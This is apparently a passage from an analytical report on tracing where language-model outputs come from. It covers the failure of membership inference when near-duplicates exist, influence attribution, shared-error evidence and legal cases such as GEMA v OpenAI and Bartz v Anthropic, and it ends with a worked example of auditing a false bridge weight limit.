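Near-duplicates are a serious problem for membership tests, which researchers usually calibrate on texts that have none in the training data. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, tested what happens when a text does have near-duplicates there. They took 200 articles from CC-News, an archive of online news, that had near-duplicates on other sites. They then fine-tuned 128 copies of Pythia-2.8B, varying separately whether the exact article and its near-duplicates were in the fine-tuning data, which gives four combinations, or "worlds".

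The ordinary threshold in the table should wrongly flag 5% of absent articles if they have no near-duplicates in the data. The raised threshold keeps the rate at 5% even if they do have near-duplicates.

| Exact article in the data? | Near-duplicates in the data? | Flagged at the ordinary threshold | Flagged at the raised threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 5% (by design) | at most 5% |
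| No | Yes | 88% | 5% |
| Yes | No | 34% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 99% | 17% |

At the ordinary threshold, the test flagged articles that were not in the data but had near-duplicates there far more often than articles that were in the data but had no near-duplicates. Raising the threshold prevents most of these false positives, but the test then misses most of the articles that were in the data.

LiRA, with a separate threshold for each article, did no better. At a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, it wrongly flagged 99.7% of the articles that were absent from the data but had near-duplicates in it. For absent articles without near-duplicates, the rate stayed at 1% to 2%. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds that the exact article was in the data by about 62 (the likelihood ratio) if there are no near-duplicates, but by only about 1 if there are, which makes it no evidence that the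 article was present.

An auditor's overall false-positive rate depends on how common near-duplicates are. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 articles from the same archive and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. Suppose the same share of the absent articles had near-duplicates in the training data:

overall false-positive rate = 0.811 × 1% + 0.189 × 99.7% ≈ 20%

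An auditor who reported a rate of 1% would be wrong by a factor of 20.

Liu and colleagues also retrained the model after removing near-duplicates, meaning articles that were at least 80% similar by their measure. The test still flagged 92% to 99% of absent articles that had less similar relatives in the data, despite a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. When the relatives were paraphrases with almost no phrases in common, it flagged only 10%. This agrees with Shilov and colleagues' finding that wording matters more than meaning. With GPT-2, a smaller model, near-duplicates raised the share of absent Wikipedia passages wrongly flagged from 1.4% to 81%.

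These models were fine-tuned on the articles, and membership tests are much weaker on pretraining data, so the 99.7% figure probably doesn't carry over to pretraining. But in pretraining too, a threshold that assumes there are no near-duplicates doesn't limit the error when there are some.

The exact article does leave some trace of its own. When the near-duplicates were present in every case, the AUC for detecting the exact article was 0.75, compared with 0.98 for detecting near-duplicates when the exact article was absent. To use that trace, an auditor has to find the near-duplicates and train reference models on them too. For an article with eight near-duplicates, the false-positive rate was 70% with one of them in the reference data and 19% with two. It took four to bring the rate down to 6%, close to the nominal 5%.

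Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors who can't rule out near-duplicates give no verdict on the exact text. The auditors can still report that the model was exposed to the family of near-duplicates, and use training records to establish which texts in that family it was trained on.

### Influence divided among fifty documents

Influence methods also have trouble when many documents teach the same thing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. They taught each fact in between 1 and 50 differently worded documents. They then asked about each fact and measured what share of its n documents a method ranked in the top n. TRAK, a method related to TrackStar, found about 90% with one document per fact but less than 10% with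 50. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%.

Part of the explanation is that the usual gradient shrinks as a model becomes confident:

usual gradient = (1 − *p*) × gradient of the log-odds loss

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token, and the log-odds loss is −log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). At *p* = 0.99, the gradient of the usual loss is only a hundredth of the gradient of the log-odds loss. A document can therefore get a low score on the token that states the fact because the model has learned that token well. Averaging over the whole document then weakens the remaining signal further by including irrelevant words.

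Yu and colleagues used the log-odds gradient instead and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, this raised the share of those documents that gradient similarity found from 1% to 100%. The improvement is impressive, but the method recovers the whole group of 50 and gives no reason to choose one of them as the source.

Retraining without one document doesn't settle the matter either. As *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains, this removes only the information that no other document contains.

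### One report on 200 sites

Suppose a news agency reports that repairs to the stone bridge cost £3.1 million, when the true figure is £1.3 million. Two hundred news sites reprint the report. A developer then trains model C on a crawl that includes 180 of the reprints. The crawl missed the other 20 and the agency's own page, which is behind a paywall. When asked what the repairs cost, model C outputs £3.1 million.

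This is a large family, but a realistic kind. Metales and colleagues found no group of near-copies spread over more than 50 outlets, but their sample held only about 28% of the archive. They labelled 150 of the linked pairs of articles with help from an AI assistant. In 52 pairs, both articles carried the same agency story, and in 40, the outlets had the same owner. False matches caused by shared text, such as login pages, accounted for 27.

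The reprints wouldn't all be identical. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) describes how American news agency stories could change on the way to local newspapers. The agency's staff edited them, local bureaus (the Associated Press had around 100) could edit them again, and newspapers cut them to fit the page. If one bureau deleted the sentence about the bridge's arches, all the newspapers it supplied would lack that sentence. A textual editor could use the omission to group those newspapers' reprints, even if nobody had kept the bureau's version.

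| Method | What it could tell the auditor | What it could not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search of the corpus for the model's wording | Which reprints contain the same words | Which of them the model learned the figure from |
| Comparison of shared errors and gaps | Which reprints came through the same bureau | Which reprint the model used, if it repeats only what they all say |
| Source criticism | That the 200 reprints count as one report | Which reprint the model learned from |
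| Influence scores | That the reprints as a group made the figure more likely | The role of any one reprint, since 179 others remain without it |
| Membership test | That the model trained on some version of the report | Whether one site's page was included; the 20 missed pages might test positive too |
| Random code hidden on one site | Whether the model trained on that site's version, if the code appears often enough | Whether the figure came from that version |
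| The developer's list of crawled pages | Exactly which 180 reprints were in the corpus | Which of them affected the answer |

OLMoTrace shows at most ten documents for each phrase, so any one of the 180 reprints would have about a 6% chance of appearing. It also merges overlapping matches, which can create a passage that doesn't appear in full anywhere in the corpus, as *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out. The highlighted sentence might therefore combine the beginning of one bureau's version with the end of another's.

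A program that groups near-copies would find most of the reprints but not the rewritten versions. When Metales and colleagues edited 200 articles as a newspaper might, by removing the agency credit and cutting the end, their program linked 92% to the originals. When three language models rewrote the same articles, the program linked none. Grouping also doesn't show who copied whom, because two articles that each summarise a press release would end up in the same group as a third that copies one of them.

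### An error found in only one copy

A defender of the editor's method can reply that a distinctive error in just one of a family of near-copies can identify that copy. Suppose the engineer's name is Halmar, and one site's spelling checker changed it to "Hallmark". If model C gives the cost as £3.1 million and calls the engineer Hallmark, that site's page becomes a strong candidate for the source. The Epictetus manuscript supports this reply, and so does the trace that an exact article leaves when its near-duplicates are present. But the error has to meet several conditions.

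The error must occur in only one copy. The auditor has to search the full corpus for it, including in reworded versions and text generated by other models, because any page that copied the error would be an equally good candidate. A web search isn't enough, since the corpus may contain pages that are no longer online.

The error must also be one that two sources are unlikely to make independently. "Hallmark" may not meet this test, distinctive as it looks, because another site with the same spelling checker could produce it too, just as separate translators from Farsi could each produce "vegetative electron microscopy". A model might even make the substitution itself, because "Hallmark" is a far more common word than "Halmar". The auditor should therefore put the same questions to models trained on the other reprints but not on this one.

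Model C must have retained the error despite the other copies, which is probably the hardest condition to meet. If 179 reprints have "Halmar" and one has "Hallmark", a model that followed those proportions would write "Hallmark" about once in 180 answers. The auditor would need about 540 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. More reprints help the model retain the report but also make it less likely to repeat one site's mistake. Access to output probabilities would help, because the auditor could check whether model C gives "Hallmark" a higher probability than the comparison models do. Having several errors from the same page would help even more.

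Finally, the error has to show where the claim in question came from. Model C could have learned the name from one page and the cost from the other 179, so "Hallmark" would show only that the one page contributed the name. The evidence is strongest when the false claim is itself the unique error. The blogger's date of 1874 was such an error in 2009, until the travel site copied it.

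## What a provenance finding establishes for an audit or a court

A provenance finding can show that a model learned from a text, but not on its own that anyone did wrong. Even if a model repeats three errors that occur together on only one web page, a court deciding whether the developer is responsible would still have to consider what the developer knew and what the law required.

### From a match to responsibility

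An auditor who starts with a match between a web page and a model's output has six things to establish before the developer is responsible for that output:

1. The page existed before training ended. A dated archive copy can show this. The newspaper that printed 1874 as the bridge's opening date fails here.
2. The page was in the corpus that the developer assembled. The developer's records can show this, or a search of the data.
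3. The model trained on it. Training logs are the best evidence, followed by a random mark planted in the page and, much less reliably, a membership test.
4. The page affected the output. Retraining without the page tests this directly, and influence scores estimate it.
5. The developer knew, or should have known, that the model was likely to produce such an output. The evidence is in complaints, internal test results, emails and testimony.
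6. The developer had a duty and breached it. This is a matter of law.

Provenance methods can help with the first four, though they usually can't settle the fourth for a single page. They can't help with the last two.

A record that a company downloaded a text doesn't by itself establish that a model was trained on it. In Bartz v. Anthropic, a class action by authors, Anthropic had downloaded books from two pirate libraries. But according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, the company has stated that no part of either library was in the training corpus of any language model it has released commercially. OpenAI makes a similar claim about news articles. PayAuthors, a site that tracks such cases, reports in *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) that OpenAI says it used a blocklist to filter out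 the publishers' domains. These are the companies' own statements, not court findings.

Not every legal claim requires all six steps. A publisher that objects to the training itself may need only the first three, because its complaint is about the copying. American copyright law doesn't require proof that infringers knew they were infringing, although deliberate infringement can raise the damages. Someone harmed by a false statement may not need to identify any training page, since the harm is the same if the model made the claim up, but they will usually have to show that the developer was careless.

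### What a positive result is worth

The Stemma test detected 87.8% of related models at a false-positive rate of 1%. As with membership tests, how likely a flagged model is to be related also depends on what share of the suspects are related to begin with, so the probability isn't necessarily 99%.

Suppose a developer believes that other companies are selling copies of its model under new names. It tests 10,000 models, of which 1 in 100 is truly related:

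related models flagged = 100 × 87.8% ≈ 88

unrelated models flagged = 9,900 × 1% = 99

share of positive results that are correct = 88 ÷ (88 + 99) ≈ 47%

More than half of the accusations would be false. With the same test, the share changes greatly with the starting proportion:

| Suspects truly related | Positive results that are correct |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% |
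| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |

A lawsuit usually begins with a reason to suspect one company, such as a former employee's testimony, rather than with 10,000 suspects. If that reason alone makes a relationship as likely as not, the first row applies. But the reason has to be separate from the test. If the developer became suspicious because the two models gave oddly similar answers, part of the evidence would be counted twice.

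The 1% is an estimate based on at most 6 false positives among 672 unrelated pairs. A count of 6 would be unsurprising for any true rate between about 0.3% and 1.9%, and over that range the 47% could be anything from 75% down to 32%. The real uncertainty is greater because many of the pairs involved the same models.

A positive result from a second test with the same error rates would raise the 47% to about 99%, provided the second test's errors were independent of the first's. That is a large assumption, because two unrelated models trained on similar data might produce a false positive on both tests.

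The test in *Stemma* relies on keeping its questions private. In court, the other side's experts would normally expect to examine them, so the developer would need a new set for each dispute.

### What each method can and can't support

In Daubert v. Merrell Dow (1993), the US Supreme Court made federal judges responsible for checking that an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears about it. Among other factors, judges may consider the method's known or potential error rate. Several methods for tracing a model's claims would be hard to defend on that factor.

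| Method | Access needed | Question it answers | Error rate known? | Main false conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search for matching text | Full corpus | Does this wording occur in the training data? | Exact search is reliable; nobody has a rate for treating a match as the source | The model learned the claim from the matching page |
| Shared errors in documents | Candidate pages and the model's answers | Which page or family of pages fits the output best? | No | Two texts with the same odd error must have a common source |
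| Source criticism | Web pages and their histories | How many independent reports support the claim? | No | A claim on fifty pages has fifty witnesses |
| Stemma test | Source model's probabilities, suspect's text | Do two models belong to the same lineage? | Estimated on public models | A 1% false-positive rate means 99% certainty |
| Influence scores | Weights and candidate documents | Which documents made the answer more likely? | Not for single documents in a large model's pretraining | The top-scoring document caused the answer |
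| Membership test | Usually output probabilities | Was this text in the training data? | Only if the comparison texts are truly alike | The exact text was there, when only a near-duplicate was |
| Random mark | A mark planted before training, then text or probabilities | Did the model train on the marked version? | Yes, if the owner chose the mark at random | The claim came from the marked page |
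| Palimpsestic test | Training data in its original order, suspect's text or probabilities | Does the suspect descend from this training run? | Yes | The suspect's developer had no licence |
| Replaying an answer with altered passages | Retrieval log and the same version of the model | Did the answer draw on the fetched pages? | No general rate | If the answer stays the same, the page played no part |
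| Developer's records | Cooperation or a court order | Which texts did the model train on? | Depends on how complete they are | A text missing from the records was never used |

An error rate can also be accurate on average but useless in a particular case. A membership test with a 1% error rate on ordinary articles wrongly flagged nearly all articles that were not in the training data but had near-duplicates there. An expert witness therefore needs the error rate for texts like the one in dispute. The witness should also name the method before seeing any results.

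### Shared errors in copyright law

Courts have long accepted shared errors as evidence of copying in copyright cases. In Callaghan v. Myers (1888), a dispute over volumes of law reports, the US Supreme Court treated copied errors as some of the most telling evidence against the defendants. Because direct proof of copying is rare, American courts let a plaintiff prove it indirectly, by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works share features unlikely to arise separately. The defendant can reply that both works took the error from an older source or that each author made it independently, the same alternatives an editor considers when two manuscripts share a mistake.

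Feist v. Rural Telephone (1991) shows that proof of copying doesn't by itself establish copyright infringement. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, had planted fictitious entries in its directory to catch copyists. Feist published a directory containing four of them, along with 1,305 genuine listings identical to Rural's. Feist had plainly copied, but it won because the Supreme Court held that names, towns and telephone numbers are facts that nobody owns, and that an alphabetical list of them isn't original.

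Copyright may not protect a false fact any more than a true one. In Corbello v. DeVito (2020), a case about the musical *Jersey Boys*, a federal appeals court held that an author who presents a story as true can't later claim copyright in parts of it by calling them fiction. The blogger who mistyped the bridge's date presented 1874 as true, so the blogger would probably have no claim over the date itself, even if a model's answer clearly came from the blog. The error could still help the blogger prove that someone had copied the blog's prose.

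### Song lyrics in Munich

The Munich Regional Court's judgment in GEMA v OpenAI, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), goes further than most in drawing conclusions from a model's output. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued over nine German songs. Its lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and it produced recognisable parts of the lyrics without searching the web.

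OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in its training data, so nobody needed a membership test. The court compared the lyrics with the outputs and concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be chance. It held that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that this was itself a copy under German law. GEMA didn't have to show where a song was stored in the weights or how the memorisation worked.

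Some of the passages were short. Andres Guadamuz, a legal scholar who writes the blog TechnoLlama, counted 25 consecutive words from one song, just over 70 from another and as few as 15 from others, with invented words mixed in. He accepts that the model reproduced lyrics but finds the evidence "decidedly underwhelming". OpenAI had conceded that the model was trained on the lyrics, so the court only had to decide whether it had produced the passages by coincidence. If the training data had been in dispute, 15 words with mistakes would have been much weaker evidence.

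OpenAI also argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs. To show how a user can do this, it gave the chatbot thirteen puzzles, including another word for "without breath" and the product of six and six. Together, the answers made up lines from two of the songs. The court replied that GEMA's short questions were nothing like this. The demonstration is still a useful warning to auditors, because they can't learn much about where an answer came from if the question supplied most of it.

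The simplicity of GEMA's questions also mattered for liability. LG München I held OpenAI rather than the user responsible for the outputs, but accepted that responsibility could shift to a user who provokes them. Guadamuz strongly disagrees with holding OpenAI responsible.

Popular lyrics are the same work on every website where they appear, so nobody in this case had to find the page from which ChatGPT learned a song. Evidence that the model learned from a family of near-identical pages was enough, and provenance methods often cannot provide more than that. Such evidence would not be enough to determine which site had introduced a false date.

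The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to disclose its revenue from them, and found it liable for damages. Although the outputs and their origin were the same, the court rejected GEMA's separate claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personal rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them. The Swiss firm MME (2026) explains that the court didn't consider the alterations a serious enough interference with those rights.

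The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists OpenAI's appeal, filed in early December 2025, as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. Other courts may not follow the Munich ruling, since a British judge in a case brought by Getty Images found that the model at issue did not store copies of the works it was trained on.

GEMA has since won most of a second case in Munich, against the AI music company Suno, though that judgment isn't final either. According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the music site laut.de, Suno acknowledged using songs including "Forever Young" during development. An admission thus again settled part of the question of training.

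### Whole books from commercial models

Researchers at Stanford have obtained much longer passages than GEMA did. heise's *Autocomplete* reports how much of the first Harry Potter novel four commercial models reproduced nearly word for word, on a measure based on long stretches of identical text:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall |
| --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
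| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4% |

Claude reproduced four books almost completely, including *1984*. GPT-4.1 refused to continue, so its low score isn't evidence that it had memorised less. All four models tested have since been replaced, and these figures may not hold for the newer ones.

A model can't recite nearly an entire novel by coincidence. A model can sometimes complete a passage after training only on fragments of it, but here the fragments would together have had to cover almost the whole book. The recitation is therefore very strong evidence that Claude was trained on the novel's text. It doesn't show whether that text came from a scanned paperback, a pirated file or thousands of quotations on the web.

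That difference was decisive in Bartz v. Anthropic. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law, as was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. A model trained on the scans would produce the same sentences as one trained on the pirated files. Only a peculiarity of one file, such as a scanning error, might distinguish them, and only if the model had retained it. Ertan and colleagues, who judged that membership tests do not prove copying on their own, point out that the ruling relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions.

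Anthropic settled the remaining claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The first payments were expected in the week of 23 November, according to the settlement's official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement.

The settlement covers Anthropic's past acquisition and copying of the books. It does not establish that pirated copies were used to train Claude, although an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2026) describes the payments as following such use. Anthropic denies that the pirated files were in the training corpus of its commercial models. A book's place on the list of covered works is therefore not evidence that Claude learned from it. The settlement also leaves claims about outputs open, as the Authors Guild explains, so an author could still sue if a model recites their book.

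### The New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and a federal court in Manhattan is hearing the case together with similar ones. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted material is fair use. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November. He has not yet ruled.

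OpenAI and Microsoft argue that the models learn from the publishers' articles and don't reproduce them. To support this, OpenAI's expert searched a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of word-for-word reproduction. According to PayAuthors, OpenAI adds that the publishers' own experts found similarly tiny rates.

Twenty-four in 20 million is 1.2 per million, and a billion conversations at that rate would contain about 1,200 cases. The figure is relevant to how often ordinary users receive copied text, but it doesn't measure how much the models have memorised, because hardly anyone asks a chatbot to recite an old news article. A very low rate in ordinary use is compatible with the Stanford results, where the researchers were trying to obtain the text. The count also doesn't cover paraphrases.

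The source of an answer could also matter legally. OpenAI accuses the publishers of confusing pretraining with ChatGPT's separate browsing feature, which fetches current news. The publishers argue that neither training on their articles nor retrieving them is fair use (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed a brief saying that training is probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers is not (described in Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). If Judge Stein adopted that distinction, a log of what the chatbot fetched would be more useful evidence than any analysis of the weights.

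Technical methods can't settle every part of the dispute. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, and OpenAI disputes the ownership or registration of millions of them. A publisher that can't show it owns an article gains little from proving that a model trained on that article.

### What outside evaluators can see

A court can order a company to hand over its records, but an auditor outside a lawsuit needs the developer's permission to see them. The training-data summaries that EU and Californian law require will rarely identify individual pages.

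Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators more access in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

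None of these terms guarantees that outsiders can search the training corpus. An employee's access may or may not include such a search, and OpenAI's assessors could run one only if their agreed scope allowed it. Redaction could also be a problem, because the name of a company that supplied training data may be confidential, and an audit of a claim's source could need to report that name.

### One audit from start to finish

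Suppose a haulage firm uses a route-planning chatbot built on model A. A dispatcher asks for the weight limit on the stone bridge, and the chatbot answers 18 tonnes. The real limit is 8 tonnes. A 15-tonne lorry crosses and cracks an arch, and the town hires an auditor. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The auditor first secures the chatbot's log and the exact version of the model. The log shows that the chatbot fetched only the town's tourist page before it answered, and that page doesn't mention a weight limit. When the auditor removes the page, the answer stays the same. The auditor then asks model A the question 200 times in different words, without any fetched pages, and 166 of the answers are 18 tonnes. The false figure is therefore in the weights and wasn't a random slip.

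The next evidence is on the web, where fourteen pages give 18 tonnes, but archived versions show that thirteen of them copied a database of road restrictions. The database's owner had taken the limit from a table in a council notice. The table listed the bridge as number 1, with a limit of 8 tonnes, and the software that read it had joined the two numbers to make 18. This looks like an ideal shared error, and an auditor without access to the corpus might stop here and name the database as the source.

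The developer agrees to search its corpus and finds the database page, six of the copies and the council's notice. The developer's own software had made the same mistake when it converted the notice to text, so the corpus version of the notice also gives 18 tonnes. The error arose twice because two programs misread the same table. A web search could not have revealed this because the faulty conversion was never online. Training records confirm that model A trained on all eight documents.

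To find out which of the eight mattered, the auditor writes down the groups to test before seeing any results. The developer has a saved version of model A from before it trained on any of the eight. Starting from that version, the developer repeats the rest of the training several times for each group, with a different random seed each time.

| Documents removed | Answers that give 18 tonnes |
| --- | --- |
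| None | 81% |
| Database page and its six copies | 74% |
| Council notice, as converted by the developer | 69% |
| All eight | 4% |
| Eight random pages about other bridges | 80% |

Either group by itself is nearly enough to produce the error. If the developer had removed only the database and its copies, it might have concluded they were harmless, and the owner of the database could have said the notice was harmless too. Retraining on this scale is expensive, and many developers would refuse to do it. If one did refuse, the auditor could report only that the model had trained on eight documents with the false figure, not that they had caused the answer.

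The remaining evidence is in the developer's files. The developer's staff had reported the fault in the conversion software two months before training began. The council had also written to the developer about the wrong limit, and nobody had replied. These documents are evidence of what the developer knew, which no analysis of the model could have shown.

Tracing the claim doesn't show whether it is true or who is to blame. The auditor knows from an engineer's survey of the bridge that 18 tonnes is wrong. If the survey had confirmed the 18 tonnes, the claim's history would have been the same, and the figure misread from the table would have been right by accident.

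A court might divide responsibility among the developer, the route-planning company, the database's owner and the driver, or place it all on one of them, depending on the contracts and the local law of negligence. The developer ignored a known fault, but its terms of service may tell customers to check safety information. The route-planning company sold the chatbot to hauliers without adding a verified list of weight limits. The database's owner published the wrong figure, and the driver passed a sign at the bridge that gives the right one. The developer can repair its software and retrain the model, but the town still has to get fourteen web pages corrected.
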